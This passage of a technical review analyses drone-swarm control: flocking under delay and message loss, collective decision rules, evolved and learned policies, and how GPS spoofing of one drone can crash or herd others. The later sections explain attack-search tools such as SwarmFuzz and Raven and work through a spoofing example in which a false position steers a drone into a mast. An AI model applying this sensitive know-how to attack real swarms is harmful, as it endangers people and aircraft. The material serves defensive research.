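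| Drones | Longest delay, adding corrections | Longest delay, averaging corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 s | 1.57 s |
| 30 | 0.52 s | 1.69 s |
| 100 | 0.16 s | 1.73 s |

If one of a drone's twenty neighbours is about to collide with it, averaging divides the push away from that neighbour by twenty. A designer can instead keep the sum and limit the number of neighbours. Olfati-Saber and colleagues show that a delay below $\pi/(4\Delta)$ is always safe, where $\Delta$ is the largest total gain of any one member. For the same reason, they warn against hubs, members with very many links.

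The same paper also gives an example in which more information does harm. A vehicle with a built-in delay was comfortably stable by itself under a standard controller. Its stability margin shrank in a formation, and the formation became unstable when one vehicle also began to use its position relative to another member.

The simple rule assumes that a drone's information about itself is as old as its information about others, but a real drone normally knows its own position sooner. If each drone compares its neighbours' old altitudes with its own current one, the drones in the simple model settle however long the delay, because each moves only toward altitudes that its neighbours really had. But an aircraft also responds late to its own commands, and this lag brings back the stability limit. The quadcopters in *Outdoor flocking and formation flight with autonomous aerial robots* took about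 1.5 s to follow a change in commanded velocity. If this lag acted as a pure delay, ten such drones adding corrections with the gain above would be barely stable, and eleven would be unstable.

The lag came from the controller, the aircraft's reaction time, its inertia and a GPS receiver that updated five times a second. The separate communication delay was typically 0.4 s, give or take 0.2 s, with occasional outages lasting seconds, because the on-board computer sometimes gave other tasks priority. The formula assumes one constant delay and no inertia, so it shows what makes a group unstable but doesn't set a safe limit for a real one.

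### Lost messages

Lost messages matter less than delay when the losses are brief and scattered. Olfati-Saber and colleagues cite a theorem by Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse, in which members repeatedly average their headings while links come and go. The members will agree on a heading if the links that appear during each successive period would together connect everyone, even if the group is never connected at any single moment. The heading they agree on depends on which links happened to work, so nobody can calculate it beforehand.

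The theorem treats the pattern of links as given. In a flock, the links depend on where the drones are, and a drone that misses messages may drift out of range. For example, suppose six drones are flying at 4 m/s in two groups of three. The northern group heads 10° north of east and the southern group 10° south of east. The groups are 30 m apart, the drones' radios reach 80 m, and a single link connects the two groups. With that link, all six would settle on due east.

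If the link fails, each group agrees on its own heading, and the gap between them grows by 1.4 m every second. An outage of a few seconds does little harm because the groups are still in range when the link returns. After 36 seconds the gap reaches 80 m, and the groups are too far apart to communicate even with working radios.

Each drone in the split flock still obeys its rules. It keeps its distance from the neighbours it receives messages from, matches their velocity exactly, and stays near the middle of their group. The neighbour terms in its velocity command are therefore as small as they would be in a healthy flock. The rules don't specify how many drones the flock should have, so the drones cannot detect that half the swarm has gone.

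Splitting is the normal outcome of the three classic rules in open space. *Flocking for Multi-Agent Dynamic Systems* (Olfati-Saber, 2004) presents three algorithms. The first, which contains all of Reynolds's rules, "generically leads to regular fragmentation", meaning that the swarm breaks up from nearly all starting positions, while the other two produce flocks. Vicsek's particles also split. When 300 of them were spread thinly with little noise, they formed separate groups, each moving coherently in its own direction.

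The usual remedy is to give every member the same destination, as the goal term in the velocity formula does. If the flock splits, both halves then at least head for the same place. This works only if planners can fix the destination in advance and every drone can determine its own position, which usually requires satellite navigation. It helps less if the swarm has to choose its target on the way, because the halves may choose different targets.

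A longer radio range also reduces splitting, but it gives each drone more neighbours. If each drone adds up the corrections from all its neighbours, every extra neighbour lowers the delay the flock can tolerate. Virágh and colleagues varied the range in simulations with ten drones. With a very short range, the drones flew to the target independently and could collide. With a range close to the distance at which they repelled each other, they avoided collisions but did not form a steady flock. A steady flock needed a range of about twice that distance, together with strong damping.

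### From ten drones to thirty

Csaba Virágh, Gábor Vásárhelyi, Tamás Vicsek and their colleagues in Budapest spent years getting flocking models to work on real drones outdoors. They first built a simulator that included inertia, limited acceleration, GPS error, slow sensor updates, limited radio range, delay and random disturbances such as wind.

Ten simulated drones following idealised rules with a one-second delay began to oscillate as they flew toward a target, and they repeatedly lost and regained their common direction. They also oscillated while hovering around the target, which could have led to collisions. The main cause was the separation rule, which pushes drones apart when they get too close. Because of the delay, a drone is pushed away late, so it keeps closing in on its neighbour and then keeps retreating after the gap is wide enough. *Outdoor flocking and formation flight with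 autonomous aerial robots* compares this to motorway traffic jams that appear for no visible reason because drivers react slowly. Weakening the repulsion reduces the oscillation but makes it harder to prevent collisions.

Virágh and colleagues damped the oscillations with the friction-like alignment term. In simulations, this restored a steady flock even with noise and a long delay. It also slowed the flock, and at extreme settings, drones that started from rest barely moved. Random noise reduced the oscillations in hovering flight because it disturbed the synchrony that sustained them.

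The method worked outdoors. Nine quadcopters flew freely for 20 minutes at 3.5 m/s in a virtual square 120 m wide. Small oscillations appeared when they reached the edges and soon died away. But in *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments* (2018), Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues described their earlier flights as "quite oscillatory" and wrote that the system could not go faster than 4 m/s because it did not handle limits on acceleration properly.

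Their new alignment rule takes braking into account. Two drones may differ in velocity only by as much as they could shed in the distance between them. At higher speeds, the permitted difference is roughly

$$\Delta v_{\max}\approx\sqrt{2ar},$$

where $a$ is the chosen braking rate and $r$ is the distance left for braking. At 2 m/s², drones with 9 m to spare may differ by 6 m/s, and drones with 1 m to spare by 2 m/s. The rule reacts only to the excess, so fast drones begin to match velocities while they are still far apart. In simulations of 100 drones at 4 m/s, it raised the average agreement in direction from 0.63 to 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

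The complete model had 11 parameters that affected each other, too many to tune by hand, so Vásárhelyi and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many settings, keeps the best and varies them. One run required 15,000 simulated flights of ten minutes each and took two to six days on a supercomputer. The algorithm scored each flight from 0 to 1 by multiplying six marks, including those for avoiding collisions, staying connected and keeping up speed. All simulations assumed a delay of one second.

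| Flocking speed | Distance flown during the delay | Radio range | Mean score of tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 4 m | 80 m | 0.81 |
| 6 m/s | 6 m | 80 m | 0.78 |
| 8 m/s | 8 m | 80 m | 0.73 |
| 16 m/s | 16 m | 160 m | 0.79 |
| 32 m/s | 32 m | 320 m | 0.63 |

The scores for the two highest speeds depend on a longer radio range and a larger arena, so they do not show that speed is harmless. At 32 m/s the simulated flocks averaged 3.5 collisions per flight, counting any approach within 3 m as a collision. There were none when the delay was under one second and the radio range was over about 240 m.

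The settings that scored best in simulation packed the drones tightly, which kept the flock connected but allowed an occasional collision. Before flying real drones, the team strengthened repulsion and alignment, accepting a sparser, more sluggish flock. Settings that are optimal in simulation are often wrong for hardware, which is one form of the reality gap.

The final flock of 30 quadcopters flew without collisions at 4, 6 and 8 m/s for 10 to 15 minutes at a time. All the drones flew at the same altitude, and some flights included virtual obstacles. On average, the nearest neighbour was 12 to 30 m away, and the smallest gaps ranged from about 5 to 15 m. Nearby drones typically received only 40 to 80% of the messages sent. Reception was nearly perfect within 20 m, where it mattered most for avoiding collisions, but long outages became common beyond 50 m. Each drone carried two independent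 radios, and when a neighbour's messages stopped arriving, it assumed that the neighbour had continued in a straight line.

This is strong evidence that local rules can cope with ordinary noise, delay and message loss. It is weaker evidence about a swarm flying to a distant target, because the 2018 model had no cohesion rule. Virtual walls around the flight area kept the drones together, so the trials did not test whether the flock would stay together in open space. The trials also took place in a remote field without jamming, where radio outages mostly affected distant drones. A jammer could cut off communication between close neighbours as well, and two radios in the same 2.4 GHz band offer limited protection against it.

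Vásárhelyi and colleagues say that each system needs its own optimisation, so changing the aircraft means tuning again, and that applying the results safely to other vehicles takes substantial experience. They also lack a rigorous analysis of when the flock is stable. They report that getting from their first flock to their second took four years of thinking, simulation, experiments and redesign.

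### Flocking without GPS

Each Budapest drone measured its own position by GPS and broadcast it. Its neighbours subtracted their own positions from it to work out where the drone was relative to them, without observing it directly. Virágh and colleagues did not model GPS outages separately and acknowledged that the system cannot work through a long one.

*Swarming Without an Anchor (SWA)* (2025) claims in its title that swarms adapt better than a single robot when localisation drops out. A lone drone that loses its position fix has only its own sensors, whereas a drone in a swarm can also measure its motion relative to its neighbours. The team tested its method in simulation and then on real quadcopters, which flew without GPS in their control loop.

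The flights still used some GPS. The drones shared their satellite positions, and the software used these to calculate where each neighbour was. It then added noise to imitate a 3D LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. As the team intended, this isolates the effect of a drone losing track of its own position, but it avoids the difficulties of real sensing, such as neighbours that disappear behind a tree or that the software misidentifies.

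Relative measurements also have a limit that better sensors cannot remove. If all drones drift north at the same speed, the distances and directions between them don't change. Olfati-Saber and colleagues therefore call the absolute motion of a formation unobservable. A swarm can keep perfect formation while the wind carries it off course, and it needs landmarks or another position fix to detect the drift.

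Other recent designs replace different parts of the information that GPS and radio provide. *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs* (2026) uses LiDAR and a controller trained by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. *GO-Flock* uses depth maps, images that record the distance to whatever each pixel shows. Both depend less on signals that an enemy can jam, but optical sensors need a clear line of sight, and fog or smoke can shorten their range.

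*Position-Based Flocking for Persistent Alignment without Velocity Sensing* (2026) presents a flocking rule that does not use measured velocities. This suits drones that watch their neighbours, because calculating a velocity from two observed positions magnifies the errors in those positions. If each position can be wrong by up to 10 cm and the two are measured a tenth of a second apart, the velocity can be wrong by up to 2 m/s. However, the Budapest flocks used velocity differences to damp their oscillations, so a flock that does not use velocities needs another source of damping.

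*FDA Flocking* (2026) addresses delay by predicting neighbours' velocities. The 30 drones used a straight-line guess, which is good in steady flight but poor in a turn. If a neighbour flying at 8 m/s makes a right-angle turn just after sending its last message, the guess is 11 m off one second later. Predicting its velocity could reduce this error if the neighbour follows known rules, but not if it dodges suddenly.

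## Conditions that change after the rules are set

The Budapest flock flew well with settings that suited one type of quadcopter, a delay of about a second and an open field. A swarm can fail even with working drones, accurate sensors and sound rules if its circumstances have changed since someone chose the settings.

In the velocity formula, a spacing weight of 7 and a cohesion weight of 1 hold two drones about 2.6 m apart. If a gust pushes them closer together, the same formula moves them apart again, so the swarm adapts within its rules. If they have to fly side by side through a gap 2 m wide, the formula needs different weights. A spacing weight of 1, for instance, would bring them to 1 m apart. If the task changes from reaching a goal to searching a valley, the swarm needs a different rule, because the formula has no term for ground the drones have already searched, and changing the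 weights can't add one.

Fixed local rules can handle only the gust. For the gap and the valley, an operator or a higher layer of software has to detect the change and supply new settings or new rules.

### How a swarm gets locked in

Collective choice is a revealing case, because designers can write rules meant to cope with change and the rules may still fail. Suppose a swarm has to agree on which of two roads to watch. Each drone supports one road at a time and revises its choice after hearing from others. Researchers call this a best-of-n problem, where n is the number of options. Two simple rules are common:

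- Majority rule: a robot adopts the option that most of a small group of neighbours support.
- Voter rule: a robot copies one neighbour chosen at random.

Suppose the swarm has settled on the north road when the south road becomes the better one. A share $p$ of the drones, 5%, discovers this and supports the south road. Each drone then looks at three random opinions and adopts the majority. It picks the south road only if at least two of the three favour it, so the new level of support is

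$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3=3(0.05)^2(0.95)+(0.05)^3\approx 0.007.$$

Support for the correct choice falls from 5% to about 0.7% in one round and below 0.02% in the next. In a swarm of 1,000, that is a drop from 50 drones to about seven and then to none. The swarm stays with its old choice because most members already support it.

Designers usually try to prevent this by having robots advertise a better option for longer. If the south road is three times as good and its supporters advertise it three times as long, the 5% of robots that support it send about 14% of the messages. The majority-of-three rule then leaves support at 5.1%, so a threefold advantage barely keeps the minority from shrinking.

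Under the voter rule, a small minority is less likely to lose support. With no difference in advertising, support for the south road would stay at 5% on average, and with the threefold difference it would rise to 14% in one round. But a small minority can still vanish by chance, and once its last supporter has gone, no robot is left for the others to copy.

### Stubborn members

In *Collective decision making in dynamic environments*, Prasetyo, De Masi and Ferrante (2019) simulated swarms of 100 to 10,000 robots that choose between two sites. Each robot visits the site it supports, measures its quality and returns to a central nest to advertise it. The advertising time is random but proportional, on average, to the site's quality. The robot then applies the voter rule. The researchers swapped the two sites' qualities after 12,000 of 40,000 simulated seconds and ran each setting 50 times.

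When one of two sites was three times as good as the other, a swarm of 100 robots agreed on the better site and stayed with it after it had become the worse one. Each robot visits only the site it supports, so once they all agreed, none could measure the other site's improvement.

Prasetyo and colleagues then added stubborn robots, which never change their opinion. Half always support one site and half the other, so a few robots keep visiting the unpopular site and can recruit others when it improves.

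| Stubborn members | One site three times as good | One site 5% better |
|---|---|---|
| None | A swarm of 100 agrees but never switches | A swarm of 100 makes no reliable choice |
| 5% of the swarm | Swarms of all sizes switch | Swarms of 1,000 and 10,000 switch, but over 20% of robots still support the worse site |
| 20% of the swarm | A swarm of 100 switches | A swarm of 10,000 stays split almost evenly |
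| Ten robots in total | Swarms of 100 and 10,000 switch | Swarms of 1,000 and 10,000 switch, but a swarm of 100 fails |

Too many stubborn members do harm when the options are similar. In a swarm of 10,000 with 5% stubborn members, 250 robots permanently advertise the worse site, which offsets much of the better site's 5% lead in advertising time. Five stubborn robots per site are enough to restart the choice without distorting it. In a swarm of 100, however, those ten robots make up a tenth of the members, which may be one reason that swarm failed.

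The team also tested a version without stubborn robots, in which every robot has a small chance of switching at random after applying the voter rule. In a swarm of 10,000, a chance of 0.1% worked about as well as ten stubborn robots. A chance of 2% pulled the swarm toward an even split, and a chance of 0.01% made a swarm of 1,000 switch late and at unpredictable times. The method therefore adds another setting to tune, and the best value depends on the swarm's size and on whether speed or accuracy matters more.

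Stubborn members need less tuning, but a designer has to know all the options beforehand to assign robots to them. If an enemy opens a third road during the mission, no stubborn drone will be watching it.

### Why less communication can help

Talamali, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *When less is more*, dropped that requirement. They used 50 Kilobots, small robots with very limited sensing and computing. The sites were virtual, and a tracking system signalled each robot when it had reached one. The robots wandered and could discover new sites themselves. Under one of the rules tested, a robot that found a better site than its own could switch to it.

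Each robot broadcasts only the location of the site it supports, and it broadcasts more often if it rates the site highly. A robot reads one randomly chosen message at a time. If the message names a different site, the robot becomes undecided. It then adopts the site named in a later message and visits that site to judge its quality for itself.

At the start of the main experiment, all 50 robots supported a site with a quality of 0.6, and a new site with a quality of 0.8 appeared. A run counted as a success if, on average, more than 80% of the robots supported the new site during the last ten minutes. The team made six runs with real robots and 100 simulations for each of two communication ranges. The swarm switched every time with the short range, but did not switch reliably when every robot could communicate with every other. In further simulations with sites of quality 0.7 and 0.8, fully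 connected swarms of more than ten robots never switched.

So more links do not always improve a group's decisions, contrary to common belief. Talamali and colleagues attribute this to dilution, because a robot with $m$ neighbours reads any one neighbour's message with a chance of about $1/m$ and so seldom reads a minority's messages among the many from the majority.

Suppose that one robot of the 50 has found the new site and that everyone hears everyone. Each of the others receives messages from one supporter of the new site and 48 supporters of the old one. Allowing for the more frequent broadcasts, the chance that it reads a message for the new site is

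$$\frac{0.8}{0.8+48\times 0.6}\approx 0.027.$$

Reading the minority's message once only makes the robot undecided. It must read the message again to adopt the new site, and the chance of reading it twice in a row is about 0.07%. Meanwhile, the discoverer receives only messages supporting the old site and soon abandons its choice. With a short range, the discoverer may have a single neighbour. Each site then has one supporter, and the new site has an edge because its messages are more frequent. The team's mathematical model predicts the same problem for robots that switch directly, without the undecided stage, and fewer links also worked better in simulations with a local majority rule.

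Shortening the communication range helps only up to a point. If the range is very short, robots seldom meet and the swarm takes a long time to switch, so an intermediate range works best. Robots with noiseless sensors could do well without communicating at all. A fully connected swarm spreads a piece of news fastest, so a drone that detects an incoming missile should alert every other drone, even if the swarm restricts its votes to close neighbours.

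Flocking, by contrast, benefits from a longer range, which helps keep the flock steady and together. A designer could let drones receive positions from far away but count votes only from nearby drones, though this would add another setting to choose.

Prasetyo and colleagues' findings seem to contradict the Kilobot result. In their swarms with ten stubborn members, a hundredfold increase in density had no visible effect, and larger swarms switched more consistently. This is probably because the majority can never win over stubborn robots, so the minority survives however many opposing messages it receives. A newly discovered site has no stubborn supporters to keep its minority alive. Talamali and colleagues likewise argue that stubborn robots work because they make the two camps less unequal.

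With all these remedies, the robots still measure quality as the designer defined it. Suppose drones rate a road by the number of vehicles on it, and the enemy starts moving supplies on foot along a forest track. A swarm with the ideal number of stubborn members and the ideal range would still quickly and correctly agree on the road with the most vehicles.

### Rules evolved in a wargame

Military tasks involve more settings than a choice between two sites does. In *The American Way of Swarm*, Schuety and Will (2018), two US Air Force officers then studying at the Naval Postgraduate School, used an evolutionary algorithm to tune them, as the Budapest team had done. They built a computer wargame in which 50 small drones defend a base against 150 enemy teams armed with weapons such as mortars, on a map 7.6 miles square. The drones only search, and Schuety and Will assumed that other friendly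 forces would deal with any enemy team the drones detected. Each enemy hit adds 1% to the base's total damage, which can exceed 100%.

The drones coordinate much as ants do with scent. Each drone keeps a map of "heat" and is drawn towards hotter areas. A sighting heats the surrounding area, a search cools it, and the heat slowly returns as the search becomes out of date. Six numbers control this behaviour, including how often a drone moves at random, how far heat spreads from a sighting and how far a drone may go from the base.

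The enemy had six numbers of its own, which evolved in turn with the drones' numbers. One experiment ran 780,000 games over two days. Average damage, measured against a fixed baseline adversary, fell from just over 120% to 41%.

Schuety and Will report a 78–82% reduction in damage, but that figure is the difference in percentage points. The relative reduction was about two-thirds. The drones' initial settings were scattered almost at random over the possible values, so the gain is an improvement on arbitrary settings. The thesis does not compare the evolved rules with rules an experienced officer might have written.

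The evolved numbers closely fit the scenario. The drones learned to search only about as far out as the enemy could shoot, which was 1.5 miles. Schuety and Will explain that each drone sees only the tile below it, so 50 drones can search a small area thoroughly but not a large one. They infer that more drones or better sensors could have produced a wider search. The enemy learned to attack at once because the drones took off in stages and only 15 of the 50 were in position in the early minutes.

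If the enemy brought mortars with twice the range, it could fire from an area four times as large. Drones with the old search limit would leave almost three-quarters of that area unwatched, even if every drone followed its rules.

Tests against the baseline adversary provide little evidence about such changes. The baseline came from earlier runs of the same wargame, with the same map, numbers, speeds and weapons. It was separate from the enemies that evolved in the final experiment but probably resembled them, because two of the earlier runs began from different populations and ended with similar enemies. The attackers' starting points varied from game to game, which kept the drones from memorising them, but messages between drones always arrived.

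Schuety and Will acknowledge that the drones would not perform as advertised if the designers had underestimated the enemy's speed or range. They suggest testing this by playing the original drones against enemies evolved under different assumptions, but leave that to future research. They showed that evolution can quickly fit simple rules to a known scenario, but did not measure how much of the gain would survive against a different enemy.

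Fast training is a partial answer. If it takes two days, a force could repeat it whenever conditions change, and the thesis proposes software that would let operators at forward bases do so. Retraining would help with a new season or map, but not with a change the operators have not recognised or an enemy who changes tactics more often than every two days.

### Learned policies

Another approach is to replace hand-written rules with a learned policy, a function that turns what a drone observes into its next command. Reinforcement learning can train a neural network to act as the policy, and the network can respond to combinations of conditions that a designer would never list one by one. In *A Comparative Study on Decision Making Mechanisms in a Simulated Swarm*, for example, robots with neural networks coped better with a changing environment and with larger swarms than robots with the voter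 rule.

*Probabilistic Energy Modeling Unifies Versatile Swarm Control* (2026) reports a single policy that achieved success rates of 96 to 100% in simulated flights through obstacles, from 10 drones among 10 obstacles to 100 drones among 50. Without retraining, the policy also controlled two types of real quadcopter, including a 29-gram model, indoors and in woodland without GPS. The tasks included racing, patrol, pattern formation and exploration. One set of hand-tuned flocking weights would probably not work across all these tasks and conditions.

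Other learned policies are much more brittle. *RALLY* (2025) reports tests of an earlier policy, CIHRL, in swarms of 8 to 11 drones. CIHRL's performance dropped substantially once the swarm was larger than in training, because the drones kept forming the groups they had learned and left additional targets uncovered. RALLY itself, which uses a large language model, scored well at all these sizes. But its designers had written the maximum formation size into the model's instructions, so the policy still depended on a person to supply that limit.

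Swarms have become less dependent on training conditions that designers can foresee and vary, such as the number of drones or the density of obstacles. *Flying by Inference* (2026) still calls generalisation to missions outside the training range an open challenge. In the 2026 study with 100 drones, the swarm's tasks are to move through space and cover it, with no enemy who studies the swarm and tries to defeat it.

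Opponents are harder to vary in training than obstacles. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026), pursuing drones and their target trained against each other. Some agents overfitted, learning the habits of familiar opponents instead of a general skill. These agents sometimes responded badly or crashed when an opponent flew erratically or simply hovered. Agents that trained only against the latest version of their opponent also tended to lose the ability to handle earlier versions.

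The usual remedy is to keep training against old opponents. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents play half their games against the newest opponent and half against a pool of past ones. Each past opponent has a weight of $(1-x)^2$, where $x$ is the learner's score against it, so an opponent against which the learner scores 0.5 appears 25 times as often as one against which it scores 0.9. This helps agents keep old skills and concentrates training on their weaknesses. But every opponent in the pool came from the same simulator, with the same aircraft and the same definition of winning, much like the baseline adversary in the wargame.

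Competition seems to produce some general skill. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained racing drones with little more than a reward for winning. The drones learned to overtake and block, and showed "some degree of generalization" to opponents they had not met in training. But those opponents were still racing by the same rules. An enemy in war can bring a new weapon or ignore the contest the designers had in mind.

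Training a swarm for more varied conditions also slows its learning. *UC-PSRO* (2026) describes a simulated swarm trained to fight an adaptive adversary. During training, the software cuts links between drones at random so that the drones learn to act on old or purely local information. It also varies the mission's priorities, so that a commander can change them later without retraining, and draws opponents from a changing population. With the same amount of training, the varied priorities and opponents substantially slowed the swarm's progress toward mission success.

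Longer training does not make up for a lack of variety in training conditions. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) tested a policy for a single racing drone on 40 unfamiliar tracks and found that training beyond 500 million steps did not significantly improve its performance. Simplified simulations are part of the problem. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) notes that studies of learned drone combat often assume that every agent can observe the whole situation and that all agents have the same role.

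Against an enemy, then, the dependence has mostly moved from the weights an engineer sets to the scenarios, opponents and rewards the engineer chooses for training, where it is harder to see. Schuety and Will avoided neural networks partly because their output is hard to explain. An officer who reads the search limit in Schuety and Will's wargame can work out that it suits mortars with a range of 1.5 miles. A network trained on the same scenario would contain a similar assumption, but spread over so many weights that nobody could look it up.

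## False positions and the exploitation of known rules

A swarm that tolerates a normal amount of sensor error can still fail if an adversary chooses the error. Ordinary GPS error is as likely to point away from a mast as toward it, but an adversary who can choose the error will pick the one that does the most damage.

Suppose a drone steers by the average position of sixteen neighbours, and each reported position is off by about 2 m in a random direction. The errors largely cancel, leaving the average off by about 0.5 m. If an adversary makes all sixteen errors point the same way, the average is off by the full 2 m, although no single report is worse than before.

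An adversary can search for rare failures that random testing may miss. Suppose a false position causes a crash in only three of 1,000 possible combinations of drone, direction of error and moment. A random fault would have a 0.3% chance of causing a crash, and a hundred test flights, each with one random fault, would have a 74% chance of showing no crash. An adversary with a copy of the software could try all 1,000 combinations in a simulator and use one that works.

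### How one false position crashes another drone

*SwarmFuzz* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023) describes how a false GPS signal to one drone can make a different drone crash. In its example, five simulated drones are flying to a destination, and drone 5 is about to pass an obstacle on the right. Drone 4 receives a false GPS position and broadcasts it to the others. Drone 5 calculates that the gap between itself and drone 4 has grown, so its cohesion term pulls it toward drone 4. The pull outweighs obstacle avoidance, and drone 5 flies into the obstacle.

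Drone 5's own GPS works correctly throughout, and the drone has the obstacle's exact location. Drone 4 does not crash, so an investigator would have trouble identifying it as the cause. Encrypting the radio messages does not help, because the position drone 4 sends is already false before encryption.

The velocity formula used earlier shows how a false position changes the balance between the rules. Drone V flies east with one neighbour, T, which is 4 m ahead and has already passed a mast. The mast is 2 m from V, ahead and to the left (1.2 m east and 1.6 m north). The weights are 1 for the goal, 7 for spacing, 1 for cohesion and 2 for obstacles. Both drones have the same velocity, so alignment adds nothing. In the right-hand column, T reports a position 7 m too far north.

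| Weighted term for V (east, north), m/s | T reports its true position | T reports a false position |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | (1.00, 0) | (1.00, 0) |
| Spacing | (−1.75, 0) | (−0.43, −0.75) |
| Cohesion | (4.00, 0) | (4.00, 7.00) |
| Obstacle | (−0.60, −0.80) | (−0.60, −0.80) |
| Sum | (2.65, −0.80) | (3.97, 5.45) |
| Command after the speed cap | (0.48, −0.14) | (0.29, 0.40) |

With the true position, V veers slightly south and clears the mast, but with the false one it heads almost exactly for the mast at top speed. The obstacle term is the same in both columns, but with the false position it is too small to counter cohesion, which grows with distance and has no upper limit.

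The mast's push grows as V approaches, so V may not crash. Whether it does depends on how long the false pull exceeds the push and how quickly V can turn after that. The Budapest trials showed that a quadcopter can take more than a second to follow a new command.

### What the searches found

Yao and colleagues built two tools that look for such weaknesses before a mission. Both use fuzzing, which tests software by trying many inputs and watching for failures. Each tool takes a simulated mission that normally runs without a collision, gives one drone a constant false GPS offset, and searches for a case in which a different drone crashes or gets stuck. The offsets were small enough that most detectors for single drones would ignore them as normal GPS error.

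SwarmFuzzGraph, the 2023 tool, uses a graph to estimate which drone most influences the others and starts with that drone. SwarmFuzzBinary, which Yao and colleagues added in the 2026 paper, simulates how each drone reacts to false positions from each of the others.

The team tested two controllers in a simulator called SwarmLab. The "Vicsek" controller is a version of the Budapest group's 2018 model, not the particle model of 1995. Its drones flew to a destination past one obstacle. The other controller is based on a 2002 design by Olfati-Saber, and its drones explored an area with 14 obstacles. The team ran 100 missions for each combination of controller, swarm size and offset. In the table, the lower figure in each range is for the smaller of two offsets and the higher figure is for the larger.

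| Drones | SwarmFuzzGraph, Vicsek | SwarmFuzzBinary, Vicsek | SwarmFuzzBinary, Olfati-Saber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21–49% | 28–49% | 61–75% |
| 10 | 36–59% | 42–65% | 87–99% |
| 15 | 54–74% | 83–94% | 97–100% |
| Average | 48.8% | 60.2% | 86.5% |

These figures are the share of missions in which the tool's search found at least one weakness, not the chance that an attack on a real swarm would succeed. They also don't show that the Vicsek controller is safer, because its missions had one obstacle instead of 14.

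The searches succeeded more often with larger swarms. Yao and colleagues explain that their larger swarms were denser, which left less room to avoid a collision. All the swarms started within an area of the same size, so fifteen drones were packed more tightly than five. Size alone would be expected to have the opposite effect in a rule that averages over neighbours, because one false position counts for less as the group grows. The result is therefore evidence about crowding, and a large swarm with more space might be no more vulnerable than a small one.

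SwarmFuzzGraph found no weaknesses in missions using the Olfati-Saber controller. It reports a mission as resilient when it finds no weakness, so a designer who used only this tool would have approved all of them. SwarmFuzzBinary found weaknesses in 86.5% of the same missions. Yao and colleagues say SwarmFuzzGraph failed because its graph did not capture how members of that swarm influence each other, and because its search tended to overshoot the timing that would have caused a crash.

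A crash found in simulation proves that the simulated swarm has a weakness, since anyone can replay it. But a search may find no crashes only because its method was unsuitable. That includes searches with SwarmFuzzBinary, which looked only at constant sideways errors in a single drone.

The 2026 paper also measures how much the choice of error matters. For five drones with the Vicsek controller and the larger offset, the team replaced parts of SwarmFuzzGraph with random choices:

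| How the tool chose the drones | How it chose the timing | Missions with a weakness found |
|---|---|---|
| At random | At random | 8% |
| At random | Guided | 5% |
| By influence | At random | 12% |
| By influence | Guided | 49% |

The false offset was equally large in all four versions, yet the fully guided search succeeded about six times as often as the fully random one. (The 2023 abstract reports a tenfold advantage over random fuzzing, but in this table the gap is that large only for the version with randomly chosen drones and guided timing.) Even the random version was harsher than ordinary noise, because it held the error constant and allowed up to 20 attempts for each pair of drones.

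### Why a stronger avoidance rule is not enough

The obvious fix is to give obstacle avoidance priority over cohesion, as Reynolds did for his boids. GO-Flock's correction stops any component from pushing a drone toward the nearest obstacle, and would probably have kept V away from the mast.

The Olfati-Saber controller already puts avoidance ahead of formation, but its stricter avoidance led to collisions between drones instead of collisions with obstacles. In one case, the false position drew a drone toward an obstacle. The drone stopped in time, but its neighbours boxed it in, and another drone that was still moving ran into it. In another, a drone swerved around an obstacle and crossed the path of a drone that was exploring nearby.

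Yao and colleagues describe an attraction between distant drones in the Vicsek controller, but the 2018 model had no cohesion rule. The simulated version therefore seems to differ from the one that flew 30 real drones, and the real drones may not share its weakness.

Yao and colleagues recommend planning formations so that drones pass obstacles with more clearance, accounting for sensor errors when tuning the weights, and checking GPS against other sensors. Drones that watch their neighbours with cameras, as Schilling's did, have no broadcast positions to falsify. But a drone with a false GPS position still flies off course, and its neighbours would see it move and their cohesion terms would pull them after it.

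### Coverage and herding

A false position can also spoil a task without causing a crash. In *Analyzing the Impact of GNSS Spoofing on the Formation of Unmanned Vehicles*, Ranganathan, Belfki and Closas studied drones that spread out to watch an area. Each drone watches the ground closer to it than to any other drone. It flies to the centre of that ground, broadcasts its new position and repeats the process until all the drones have about the same amount of ground to watch.

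If one drone reports a false position, its neighbours draw their boundaries in the wrong places and fly to the wrong centres. Ranganathan and colleagues simulated ten starting layouts and falsified one drone's position for one to three rounds. For some layouts, a single false round more than tripled the number of rounds the swarm needed to settle. The total distance flown rose to as much as five times normal, which would drain batteries. When the false position was close to the true one, the distance at most doubled.

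In some runs the swarm settled faster than usual, though not necessarily in a useful layout. The damage could also outlast the false signal, because an area can have several stable layouts and a brief disturbance can push the swarm into a different one. Ranganathan and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use this to create a blind spot in the surveillance. They did not test whether an attacker could steer the swarm into a particular layout.

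An attacker can also steer a swarm through its separation rule. A robot that keeps its distance from others moves away from the positions it has recorded for them, so someone who can falsify those positions can push it, much as a dog herds sheep. Yeke, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems*, built a tool called Raven to find such attacks. It searches for the fewest and smallest falsifications that produce an effect such as herding, while keeping them within the range of normal sensor noise.

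Yeke and colleagues tested two collision-avoidance methods: ORCA, a geometric rule, and GLAS, which uses a neural network. A single piece of false data could push robots off course or even make them collide, and using a neural network did not remove the problem. The researchers used two simulators and small real drones called Crazyflies, and traced the effects to five design flaws.

An enemy could also herd a swarm without false data by flying a real drone close to it, because the separation rule would make the swarm's drones move away. Yao and colleagues mention an earlier testing tool, SwarmFlawFinder, that uses an outside drone. They consider such attacks expensive and easy to detect, since the swarm can look for intruders.

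### The contest over cross-checks

A swarm can detect GPS spoofing in a way that a lone drone can't, because its members can measure how far apart they are without GPS. *GPS-Spoofing Attack Detection Mechanism for UAV Swarms* (Mykytyn, Brzozowski and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that calculates the distance between each pair of drones from their GPS positions and compares it with the distance measured by ultra-wideband radio, which uses very short pulses. The system raises an alarm if the two distances differ by more than a set threshold.

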